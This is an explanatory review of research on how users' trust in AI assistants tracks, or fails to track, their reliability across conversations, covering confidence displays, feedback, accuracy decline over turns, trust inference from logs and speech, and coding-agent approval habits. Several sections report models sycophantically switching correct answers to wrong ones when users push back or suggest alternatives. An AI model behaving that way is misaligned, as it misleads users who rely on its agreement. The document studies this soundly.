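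Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with a factual error in the reasoning, so some of them noticed the errors. The AI's closing statement about its certainty affected acceptance at least as much, although it carried no information about the answer. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the AI said it was certain, 91% when it said nothing about certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt.

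Reasoning steps can help users find errors, but flawed steps sometimes lead to a correct answer. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the AI places Miami in California and then correctly concludes that Miami isn't on the West Coast. A participant who rejected that conclusion because of the flawed reasoning would be underrelying on the AI. The study's questions were also easy enough that many participants probably knew the answers already.

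### Stated confidence

An AI's stated confidence is useful only if users know how to interpret it, which they can learn from feedback. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 answers to made-up questions, each with a confidence score from a simulated AI. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then saw the result.

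In the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was generally higher when it was right. Another group saw ten answers like these, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. Their bets averaged 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group. After the five errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with the control group's 5.2.

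The group could again tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but still bet less than the control group. In a version of the experiment that varied the number of errors, people who had seen five judged 90% of the last 20 answers correctly, compared with 92% in the control group, yet they bet an average of only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets on the other subject also fell, by about half as much as bets on the subject with the errors.

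These participants learned the result within seconds of every bet. More recent work suggests that without such feedback, people take expressions of doubt at face value. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, participants judged whether an AI had picked the right piece:

| AI's message | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
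| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| Description, plus doubt on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| Description, plus doubt based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |

The last two messages made the AI sound about equally unsure, and participants could not tell that only one kind of doubt was informative. They judged less well when the AI's own doubts were added to a precise description than when they saw the description alone, with the gap between right and wrong choices falling from 21 points to 10.

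On the turns in the puzzle study, the AI's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating its right choices from its wrong ones. Poelitz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate. Participants in the puzzle study judged recorded exchanges, so the findings don't show whether people would learn to ignore unhelpful doubts over a longer collaboration. The betting game suggests that they could if they regularly saw the outcomes.

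### Why users fail to learn

Missing feedback is the best-supported explanation, because Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random and it made a large difference. The hints contained no rhetoric, rapport or reasoning, yet without feedback, a record of being helpful made almost no difference to how people treated them either. People can therefore fail to learn from experience even without persuasion or rapport.

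Persuasive fluency better explains why people follow an AI so often. It may also weaken the effect of feedback, since an unhelpful assistant with a known bad record still persuaded 21% of participants in conversation, compared with 6% with hints. But conversation also helped people distinguish true answers from false ones. In the early rounds of Experiment 3 without feedback, assistants persuaded participants in 81% of disagreements when arguing for true answers and 48% when arguing for false ones. With hints, participants were no better at resisting false answers than true ones.

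The effort of checking can't explain the results of Jones and colleagues, because they excluded anyone who admitted to consulting outside sources. In ordinary use, though, checking is often the only way to get feedback before a decision has consequences. A user who finds checking too much trouble will be in much the same position as the participants in Experiment 2. The effort of checking is therefore better understood as one cause of missing feedback than as an alternative explanation.

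High starting trust explains how much users rely on an AI, but not why they fail to adjust that reliance. Participants who began with high trust still became more sceptical when feedback showed them errors. Trust could still slow learning indirectly through the loop Lee and See describe, in which people monitor a system less when they trust it. *The Decision to Verify* is consistent with this but can't establish it because of when it measured trust. Researchers could test the idea by giving users different first impressions of the same AI, making checks easy for some and slow for others, and following them over many conversations.

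A user can also create her own feedback. Suppose the analyst picks ten of the AI's figures at random and looks them up. If the AI is right about 70% of figures, she has an 85% chance of finding at least two errors. If it is right about 95%, the chance is only 9%. Ten checks at five minutes each would take 50 minutes, which is a lot for one report but not for a tool she uses every month. She has to choose the figures at random because if she looks up only the ones that seem doubtful, she will probably overestimate how often the AI is wrong and still miss plausible errors.

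## When the AI's reliability changes during a conversation

The analyst can judge an AI's reliability by checking ten of its figures, but only if that reliability stays the same. If the AI becomes less reliable as the conversation gets longer, the level of trust that was right at turn 1 is too high by turn 7, and she has to keep lowering her trust to stay calibrated.

Suppose an AI's accuracy falls evenly from 95% at the first turn to 65% at the seventh. One user trusts it at 80% throughout. Another notices each fall one turn late.

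| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy (%) | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 |
| Steady user's trust (%) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Steady user's gap | −15 | −10 | −5 | 0 | +5 | +10 | +15 |
| Late user's trust (%) | 95 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Late user's gap | 0 | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

The steady user's trust and the AI's accuracy both average 80% over the session, so her average gap is zero. But her mean absolute gap is 60 / 7, or about 8.6 points per turn, and by the end she overtrusts the AI by 15 points. The late user has a larger average gap, +4.3 points, but her trust is closer to the AI's accuracy on most turns and only 5 points too high at the end.

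A researcher who collects one rating at the end has to choose which accuracy to compare it with. The steady user's rating of 80% is 15 points below the AI's accuracy on the first turn, equal to its average accuracy, and 15 points above its accuracy on the last turn. The average is relevant if the user is deciding whether to send the whole draft, while the latest accuracy is more relevant if she is deciding whether to accept the next answer.

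The timing of ratings can also create a false gap. In Ding and colleagues' chatbot, an observer lowered the AI's trustworthiness score before the participant had seen the faulty reply, so the log paired the new score with the participant's old trust. In one session this produced a gap of +0.38, which shrank to +0.16 at the next step, after the participant had read the reply. In the example above, the same mismatch would make a user who adjusted at once look like the late user. Researchers can avoid this by pairing each rating with the last reply the user had read.

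### Do models get worse as a conversation grows?

Models usually do worse when they get a task in pieces over several turns than when they get it all at once. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), splitting tasks this way lowered GPT-5.2's score from 92.7% to 48.5%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss in systems that look up documents before answering, although at least one model kept nearly all of its performance.

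These studies compare a model's accuracy when it gets the complete question at once with its accuracy when the information arrives over a conversation, not its accuracy from one turn to the next. A model could become more accurate at every turn and still end below its score on the complete question. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 medical cases, presented either as a full record or as a simulated patient whom the model had to question and test. GPT-6 Luna reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis in 83.9% of cases with the full record and 47.4% in conversation. The other six models scored 24.8 to 36.2 percentage points lower in conversation than with the full record.

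Much of this loss occurred because the models didn't ask for the right evidence. When they instead received the best questioner's transcripts, Luna's accuracy rose to 56.3% and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 23.6% to 48.0%. Luna may therefore not have become less reliable during the conversation, but a user who expected 84% accuracy based on its score on complete cases would have overtrusted it by about 36 points.

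The evidence of decline is clearer in programming, because researchers can rerun the same tests after every change. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through 542 eight-turn conversations each. All six had a lower pass rate at the end than at turn 1, and between 40% and 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had worked earlier. For five of the models, the largest losses came at turn 2 or 3, and later turns rarely restored what had broken. Real declines may therefore be more abrupt than the steady one in the example.

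### Sticking to an answer or switching

Users can also make a model less reliable by suggesting other answers. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested this with a "stick-or-switch" procedure on 17 models and three sets of medical questions. The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong option. Each later turn offers another wrong option and asks whether the model wants to stick to its answer or switch. The measure is the share of questions on which the model has chosen the correct answer at every turn so far:

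C_T = (1 / n) × Σᵢ Πₜ 1(answer to question i at turn t is the target)

Here n is the number of questions, and the product runs over turns 1 to T. A question's product becomes 0 after one wrong choice and stays there, so C_T can never rise. A model with a constant 5% chance of a wrong choice at each turn would score 95% after one turn and 86% after three, even though its reliability had not changed. The study therefore compares the final score with the model's accuracy when it sees all the options together, and calls the shortfall a "conversation tax".

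On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, 14 of the 17 models showed this loss. GPT-5.2 fell only slightly, from 90.5% to 89.8%, while Llama-3.1 70B fell from 73.6% to 56.3%. The average loss was 16.4 points, but three Qwen-3 models account for much of it. They finished at about 6% on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets, close to what a coin flip at each turn would produce over four and three turns, respectively. This may reflect a problem with how they handled the prompts. Without these three models, the average loss on MedQA is about 8 points.

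A second test removed the correct answer, so the model had to choose "None of the above" and keep it. GPT-5.2 did so on 69.5% of MedQA questions and on about 49% of questions in each of the other sets. The paper reports these results as falls of 21 to 35 points, but its baselines are identical to the accuracy figures from the first test, so the falls seem to compare abstention in this test with accuracy in the first. The final rates still show that GPT-5.2 was much worse at maintaining that no option was right than at defending a correct answer.

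The third test measured how often a model that had chosen "None of the above" switched its answer when the next turn offered either the right answer or another wrong one. On a set of difficult real cases, GPT-5.2 switched to right answers 92.9% of the time and to wrong ones 20.1% of the time. The averages across all models were 70.6% and 47.7%.

At these rates, an AI's agreement can be weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose the analyst's AI has no reliable growth figure, and she suggests one that has a 50% chance of being right. If the AI switches at GPT-5.2's rates, its agreement raises that chance to 82%, compared with only 60% at the average model's rates.

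### Calibration error at each turn

The model's own confidence, which is separate from the user's trust, can also become less well calibrated as a conversation goes on. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, apply the usual calibration error formula to the answers from one turn at a time:

ECE@T = Σₖ (n_Tk / N_T) × |c_Tk − a_Tk|

The symbols mean the same as before, except that they cover only the answers at turn T across many conversations, and c_Tk, the model's average confidence, replaces the user's average trust. Using the user's average trust instead of c_Tk gives the calibration error of the user's trust at turn T.

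Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that is perfectly calibrated at every turn is also perfectly calibrated when all turns are pooled. The reverse is false, since the steady user in the example has a pooled error of zero but an error of 15 points at turn 7.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered a trivia question and then received a random challenge, such as "Are you certain about that?" or "That is a stupid response!". Some challenges proposed another answer, but most contained no information about the question. The model's calibration error rose from 6.4% to 26.4% because it became overconfident. It also changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. Averaged over several ways of measuring confidence, the error rose by about 10 percentage points for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 3 for Gemma2-9B.

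An analyst who tests an AI by pushing back may make its next answer worse, and the model's confidence may not fall to match. Calibration can also be poor when no one is trying to persuade the model. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) found that models were generally poorly calibrated in conversations where each turn added a helpful clue.

### How MTCal corrects the model's confidence

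Zhang and colleagues' correction, MTCal, trains a small neural network to estimate how likely the model's answer is to be right at each turn:

1. Ask the model questions with known answers, and challenge it until it changes its answer or the conversation reaches five turns. Another language model marks each answer right or wrong.
2. Calculate a raw confidence score for each answer from the probabilities the model gave to its words.
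3. Sort the answers from each turn into groups by raw confidence, and find the proportion correct in each group. If 50 second-turn answers have raw confidence between 80% and 90%, and 30 of them are right, the target for all 50 is 60%.
4. Train the small network to predict these targets from the language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The language model itself does not change.
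5. In a new conversation, use the small network to estimate confidence at every turn.

Training minimises the squared difference between target and prediction, averaged over the turns of each conversation and then over conversations:

loss = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (1 / Tᵢ) × Σₜ (target − predicted confidence)²

N is the number of conversations and Tᵢ is the number of turns in conversation i. The method uses these targets because ECE@T depends on sorting answers into groups, so standard training methods cannot optimise it directly.

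For Llama on trivia questions, MTCal reduced the calibration error at turn 2 from 26.4% to 2.3%. A version trained on all turns together had an error of 8.4% when turns were pooled but 21.3% at turn 2, so good average calibration can hide a bad turn in practice. In one conversation, the model correctly named Henry IV as the first king of the House of Lancaster. MTCal's confidence rose from 0.65 to 0.75 as the model kept this answer through two challenges, then dropped to 0.44 when the model switched to a wrong name.

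MTCal's confidence scores may still be poor at identifying individual errors. Their Brier score was 0.20, compared with 0.22 for raw confidence. If a model is right between 50% and 70% of the time, setting the confidence of every answer to the model's overall accuracy would score between 0.21 and 0.25. MTCal may therefore resemble user A, who was perfectly calibrated but could not tell which answers to check.

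Each conversation ended when the model changed its answer, so the results for later turns, such as turn 5, cover only conversations in which the model had kept its answer through every earlier challenge. The experiments used three small models and answers of a few words. Outside researchers also cannot apply MTCal to models whose hidden states are private.

### From the model's confidence to the user's trust

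Suppose the AI in the first example displays its confidence, and the user adopts that number as her trust. If the display still shows 95% at turn 7, when the AI's accuracy is 65%, she overtrusts the AI by 30 points. If the displayed confidence falls to 65% along with accuracy, her trust is well calibrated even if she never notices an error. This depends on her seeing and believing the number. Zhang and colleagues did not test users, and people without feedback often follow an AI's expressions of doubt whether or not they are informative.

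Without a signal that the AI has become less reliable, users have to notice the decline themselves. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people chose chess moves with an AI's advice. After 20 trials, the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20%. Participants' final choices were good 70% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 21% in the five trials after it and 33% in the last five. Their unaided first choices showed no similar fall, so the decline came from following the advice.

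The partial recovery suggests that people began to adjust, but of the 48 participants whom Liu analysed individually, only 8% regained at least 90% of their earlier performance. The experiment continued for only ten trials after the change, and these figures measure performance, not trust. A gradual decline might be harder to notice than a sudden one. In the sessions that Ding and colleagues logged, the estimate of users' trust did not change after 16 of the 25 events that lowered the AI's trustworthiness score, although only 15 people took part.

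### Showing users the model's internal state

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tests a display that tracks changes in six of a model's character traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The display calculates these traits from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the internal numbers that produce its replies.

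For each trait, the researchers told the model to answer 40 questions in opposite ways, such as with empathy and with detachment. They subtracted the average activations for the detached answers from those for the empathetic ones. The result is a list of numbers, v, that represents the direction of empathy inside the model. In a live conversation, the system takes the activations a at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model replies, and calculates:

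trait score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The score measures how far the model's current state extends in the direction of the trait. In a simplified example with two numbers instead of a real model's thousands, if v is (3, 4) and a is (2, 1), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / (3² + 4²) = 10 / 25 = 0.4. The system then rescales the scores so users can compare traits.

The study had 246 participants, who each chatted with two versions of the model for ten minutes. Nobody saw the trait scores in the first session. In the second, participants saw no scores, a static chart calculated before the conversation, or a dynamic chart that updated after every message. They rated the six traits before and after each chat. The researchers calculated each person's error as:

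error = √[(1 / 6) × Σ (rating − trait score)²]

They compared the ratings given after the chat with the model's initial scores, its average scores over the conversation and its final scores. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Negative numbers mean less error.

| Reference point | Either display compared with none | Dynamic display compared with static |
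|---|---|---|
| Initial scores | −0.34 | No significant difference |
| Average scores | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| Final scores | −0.35 | No significant difference |

Having a display helped modestly whichever reference point the researchers used, but the dynamic display showed an advantage only when they used the model's average behaviour (p = 0.037). Karny and colleagues treat this as the main result because they asked participants to judge the model after observing the whole conversation. That is reasonable, but they did not preregister the study. The model's final behaviour is also more relevant to a user deciding whether to trust the next reply, and the dynamic display had no detectable advantage when the researchers used that reference point.

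The reference point can even reverse which of two people seems better calibrated. Both of these participants saw the static chart:

| Participant | Error against initial scores | Error against average scores |
|---|---|---|
| P146 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| P234 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

P146 noticed that the model became cold after a change of topic and rated it as unempathetic, even though a chart still showed mild empathy. P234 used the chart to guide their ratings and hardly changed them after the conversation. P234's ratings look more accurate when compared with the model's initial behaviour, but P146's better described the conversation as a whole.

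### Predicting traits is not the same as calibrating trust

The study treats the model's internal scores as the true measure of its behaviour. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, while its internal score averaged −0.38. The study counts this as a large error, although another reader of the same replies might have agreed with the participant. The researchers showed that the scores closely follow the level of a trait they instructed the model to express (R² of at least 0.90), but this does not establish that the scores match how people experience its replies.

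The study graded participants' ratings against the same scores that appeared on the display. Karny and colleagues argue that participants could not simply copy the answer, because they had to combine scores from the whole conversation, but remembering the chart would still have helped. A more independent test would be whether the display helps users predict how other people rate the replies.

Self-reported trust rose by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale among people without a display (p = 0.014), but did not rise among those with one. Karny and colleagues suggest that the display tempered overconfidence. But a significant rise in one group and none in the other does not show that the groups differed, and the researchers did not measure whether the model's answers warranted more or less trust.

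Knowing a model's traits could still help someone calibrate their trust. If the analyst says she expects slow growth and the sycophancy score jumps, she has a reason to doubt the AI's agreement. But she might not see a jump, because in simulated conversations with the ordinary assistant, messages designed to provoke sycophancy moved that score by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.66 for empathy. A low score also would not show that the growth figure was right, since an AI can invent a number without being sycophantic.

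## Tracking trust in everyday use

Outside the laboratory, people don't rate an AI after every turn, and researchers rarely know how often its answers are right. Researchers can infer trust from what users write or say, what they do with the AI's output, or how they answer questions days later. These methods cover ordinary work and private conversations that experiments miss, but researchers need evidence that each one measures trust and not, for instance, hurry or politeness.

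### Scoring trust from transcripts

*VizTrust* (Wang, Tulk Jesso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses language models to score a user's trust each time she sends a message to an ordinary chatbot. The tool passes the conversation so far to six copies of another model, Mixtral-8x7B, each with its own instructions. Four copies act as social psychologists, each rating one kind of trust from 1 to 7 and citing evidence from the user's words. A fifth questions these four in turn, and the sixth formats their ratings for a dashboard to plot.

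| Kind of trust | What the user believes | What the model looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The AI has the skill to do the task | Accepting advice, recognising expertise, asking follow-up questions |
| Integrity | The AI is truthful and honest about its limits | Doubting sources, asking for verification, tolerating limitations |
| Benevolence | The AI acts in the user's interest | Sharing personal matters and emotions, seeking guidance |
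| Predictability | The AI behaves consistently | Mentioning satisfying past interactions |

The paper illustrates the tool with Alex, a software engineer who tells a therapy chatbot about stress at work. The chatbot keeps recommending things like meditation and time-management apps, and Alex's competence score falls sharply between the third and fifth turns. By the seventh turn all four scores are low.

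The user in the paper's sample log complains openly ("That doesn't help at all"), which makes trust easier for the models to infer. The analyst who deletes an invented growth figure without mentioning it leaves no sign in her messages that she trusts the AI less.

The signs are also ambiguous. In the sample log, the model that rates integrity counts a request for more information about meditation as a sign of doubt, although follow-up questions are supposed to indicate trust in the AI's competence. Someone who shares little about herself may think the chatbot means well but worry about who can read the conversation. In a first conversation, a user has no past interactions to mention, so the model that rates predictability has almost no evidence.

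Wang and colleagues did not compare the scores with users' own ratings, so a score shows only a language model's estimate of the trust expressed in a message, which may differ from how much the user trusts the chatbot. Researchers could test the tool by asking users to rate the same four kinds of trust after each message and checking whether the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The dashboard stays blank until the conversation ends, which would help with such a test because users can't adjust their replies to the scores.

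In the Communications of the ACM article *AIs Capture Trust Cues*, Zicheng Zhu, a researcher who did not work on the tool, calls turn-by-turn evaluation "a significant step forward". Wang suggests that an AI tutor could change its explanations and tone when a student's trust begins to waver. Using the tool this way would require stronger evidence than using it for research, because a reassuring tone, like an apology, can restore trust that the tutor hasn't earned.

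### Estimating trust from words and voice

Li (2023) checked estimates of trust against self-reports in *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*. The 24 participants ran the system that removes carbon dioxide from the air in a simulated space station, with advice from a talking agent called Bucky. Bucky's recommendations were always right in one condition and right 20% of the time in the other. After each of 12 tasks, Bucky asked six questions, such as how participants would describe its performance. Participants then filled in the 12-statement trust questionnaire by Jian and colleagues.

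Li's software measured the length of each answer and how positive its words were, accounting for negation so that "I am not happy" would not count as positive. It also measured pitch and other properties of the voice, including formants, the frequency bands that distinguish vowels. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, used these measurements to predict the questionnaire scores. With words and voice together, its adjusted R² was 0.71, so the predictions accounted for about 71% of the variation in reported trust. The most useful measurements included the positivity of the words and the average formants.

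That is close agreement, but the experiment made the task easier than it would be in everyday use. Advice that is right 100% of the time should produce a very different level of trust from advice that is right 20% of the time, so a model could predict trust fairly well just by detecting which kind someone had received. In *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2020) used speech to identify whether a person had used a good or a poor assistant. They reached up to 76% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%, and suggest that this could serve as a proxy for trust. But someone may sound irritated by a poor assistant for reasons other than distrust.

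Li notes that people rarely say "I trust you" in the middle of a task, so the experiment asked participants questions about the agent, Bucky. An analyst who types "make the second paragraph shorter" gives a model no voice and hardly any emotion from which to estimate trust. If the method needs Bucky's six questions to work, it interrupts people about as much as a short questionnaire would.

### What a usage log records

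Companies that run AI systems can record what millions of users do without asking them any questions. Each logged action has an obvious interpretation in terms of trust, but it can also be interpreted in at least one other way.

| Action | What it may indicate | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an answer | The user trusts it | She has no time to check it, or already agreed with it |
| Editing an answer | She found faults in it | She is changing the style and trusts the facts |
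| Clicking on a source | She doubts the answer | She wants to read more, or needs something to cite |
| Interrupting the AI | She saw it going wrong | She forgot an instruction or changed her mind |
| Approving an action without reviewing it | She trusts the AI to act | She is tired of being asked, or can easily undo the action |

The analyst might rewrite every sentence of an AI draft in her company's style but leave all the figures alone. Counting the changed words would make it look as if she relied on the AI very little, although she relied on it completely for the figures.

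Trust is also hard to infer from what users don't do. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites research in which people tended to trust answers with references, even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant, and trusted the answers less once they checked the references. A user who never clicks on a source may therefore trust the answer because it includes one.

Users who often criticise an AI don't necessarily catch its mistakes. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses logs from people working with coding agents, AI systems that write and change software. Users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, both when they shared the programming with the agent and when they left all of it to the agent ("vibe coding"). Despite the similar rates of pushback, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 added lines in vibe coding, compared with 0.15 in shared work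 and 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. The people and projects may also have differed, so we can't conclude from these figures that vibe coding caused the additional problems.

Logs also vary in how much they contain about each person. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used 68,000 public prompts and 140,000 donated by 52 people to study reliance on AI for personal questions. The donors gave an average of about 2,700 prompts each, enough to look for changes in one person's habits. But 52 volunteers can't show how common those changes are in the population, and personal questions often have no correct answer to judge the reliance against.

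### How supervision of coding agents changes with experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how users' supervision of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, changes with experience. Users can approve each of the agent's actions or let it proceed automatically. According to The Decoder, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used the agent for roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also increase with experience, from about 5% of the agent's steps to around 9%.

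Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Treating automatic approval as trust and interruption as distrust would imply that they trust the agent both more and less than new users do. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy. In its view, new users inspect each action before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run but still supervise it, stepping in when something goes wrong.

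The report describes the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust". But it adds that Claude Code's default settings required manual approval at the time, so some users may have wanted more automation from the start and changed the settings as they got to know the product.

A third possibility is that cautious users leave. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically, the other 80 approve each action by hand, and nobody switches. If 50 of the 80 stop using the agent, 20 of the remaining 50 users approve automatically, and the rate has doubled to 40%. Researchers have to follow the same users over time to rule this out. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, or 1.7 sessions each on average. That sample is excellent for comparing different kinds of users, but has too few sessions per person to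 show how most of them changed.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They may have come to trust the agent more, or the agent may have improved and needed less correction. In *SWE-chat*, by contrast, the interruption rate stayed between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns over time. The two results are compatible, because the average across all users can stay stable even if each user's interruption rate rises with experience.

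### When approval is not review

Approval rates for an agent's actions are especially hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that they can start to do so out of habit. But most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve too.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them unsafe, and two users each approve 97% of the requests. The careful user refuses all 20 unsafe requests, along with 10 safe ones she misunderstands. The careless user refuses 30 at random and on average stops fewer than one of the unsafe ones.

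*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a way to tell such users apart. It suggests measuring how long people take to approve a request, how often they edit or reject one, and how good a sample of their reviews is. It also suggests planting harmless but materially wrong proposals among the real ones, blocking the resulting actions, and counting how many of the planted proposals reviewers catch. This last measure is the most informative. A long delay before approval could mean careful reading or time away from the task, but a reviewer who approves eight of ten planted errors clearly provides little protection.

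People also approve things they know they haven't understood. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they had approved code they did not fully understand. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention. They might approve more as an afternoon goes on, even if their trust stays the same or falls.

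Low risk can lead developers to approve an agent's changes just as high trust can, since they need less trust to approve a change they can undo. Developers in the survey were asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, and 59% of the responses mentioned limits on what the agent could do, ways to see what it was doing, or ways to reverse its actions. Adding an undo button might therefore increase automatic approval without increasing trust in the agent.

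Product changes can affect the logs even more directly. Anthropic has since made automatic operation the default for several subscription plans. Researchers comparing sessions before and after that change would find much less manual approval, including among people who had never opened the settings.

### Asking again after an answer has been used

Logs can't show what users think, and a rating just after a conversation comes before they have tried the advice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks for a second rating later. It works in four steps:

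1. A language model checks whether a conversation with a chatbot concerns one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework.
2. If it does, a pop-up asks the user to rate the answer from 1 to 5 on trustworthiness, accuracy and other qualities.
3. The extension looks for a later email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation.
4. When it finds one, it shows the user the original answer and asks her to rate it again.

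BITE matches an email to a conversation if the number of different words that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either, is above 0.5. Suppose a conversation about a trip contains 200 different words and the hotel's confirmation email contains 80. Even if every word of the email also appears in the conversation, the result is only 80 / 200 = 0.4, and BITE misses the booking. It is more likely to detect an email that closely resembles the conversation, such as one the chatbot helped to write.

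Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

| Rating | Changed | Rose | Fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |

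Gebreegziabher and colleagues summarise the direction of the changes by subtracting falls from rises and dividing by the number of changes. For trust this gives (8 − 32) / 40 = −0.60, on a scale from −1 (every change is a fall) to 1 (every change is a rise). The index leaves out the 31 trust ratings that stayed the same, so it doesn't show how common changes were.

If the 40 changes were independent, chance would almost never produce a split of 32 to 8. But the changes came from only eight people, so one or two who became more critical could account for many of the falls. The study also tested five kinds of rating, including harmfulness, and a p-value of 0.045 for one of them would not be significant after a standard correction for five tests.

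The clarity ratings are another reason for caution. All 29 ratings that changed went down, even though the text of each answer was the same the second time. People may have found the instructions confusing once they tried to follow them, or they may rate things lower when asked again. A comparison group that gave second ratings after the same delay, but without a related email, would help separate these explanations.

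An email also doesn't prove that a participant acted on the answer, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues stress. Their interviews give better evidence of why people changed their minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. She confirmed this elsewhere and lowered her rating. Another read several research papers after discussing a school project with an AI, then raised his rating of its accuracy. Both had received ground-truth feedback that a rating at the end of the conversation would not have reflected.

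BITE did not check any answers, so it can't show whether the second ratings were better calibrated in general. It may also have changed the attitudes it was measuring. One participant said that the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily the AI agreed with her, and that she now took its feedback less seriously.

### Studies over several weeks

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students three times to see how trust develops over a longer period (*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*). About half had never used GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. During an 80-minute lecture, the students saw Copilot demonstrated and tried it on a small task. They then had ten days to use it to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines. After each stage, they reported whether their trust had changed.

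| Reported change in trust | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49% | 39% |
| No change | 34% | 24% |
| Decreased | 17% | 37% |

It is safer to conclude from these answers that students' reactions became more divided with longer use than that their trust fell after an initial rise. Even after the project, slightly more students reported an increase in trust than a decrease (28 compared with 26). Their average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" also rose slightly each time, from 2.96 out of 5 before the lecture to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project, though both rises are small enough to be chance.

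The two kinds of question may also measure different things. A student asked whether her trust has changed must remember how she felt ten days earlier, and a frustrating evening with a bug may dominate her answer. A rating of her present trust doesn't depend on that memory, though it can miss a change too small to move her rating by a point.

Students attributed changes in their trust mainly to how well Copilot had performed. Of those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. More than a third of all students, including 29% of those whose trust had risen, said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do parts of the work. A student can therefore trust Copilot more while also knowing its limits better, which an overall trust rating can't show. Shah and colleagues did not compare each student's trust with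 how often Copilot had been right for that student, so the study measured trust but not its calibration.

Trust in a social chatbot also changed differently across users. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 27 young adults in Sweden and Norway to use My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for four weeks in 2024. Participants chose what to talk about and answered open-ended questions after one week, halfway through and at the end. Some found the chatbot more natural to use over time, while others became more critical of its accuracy, lack of transparency or advertising.

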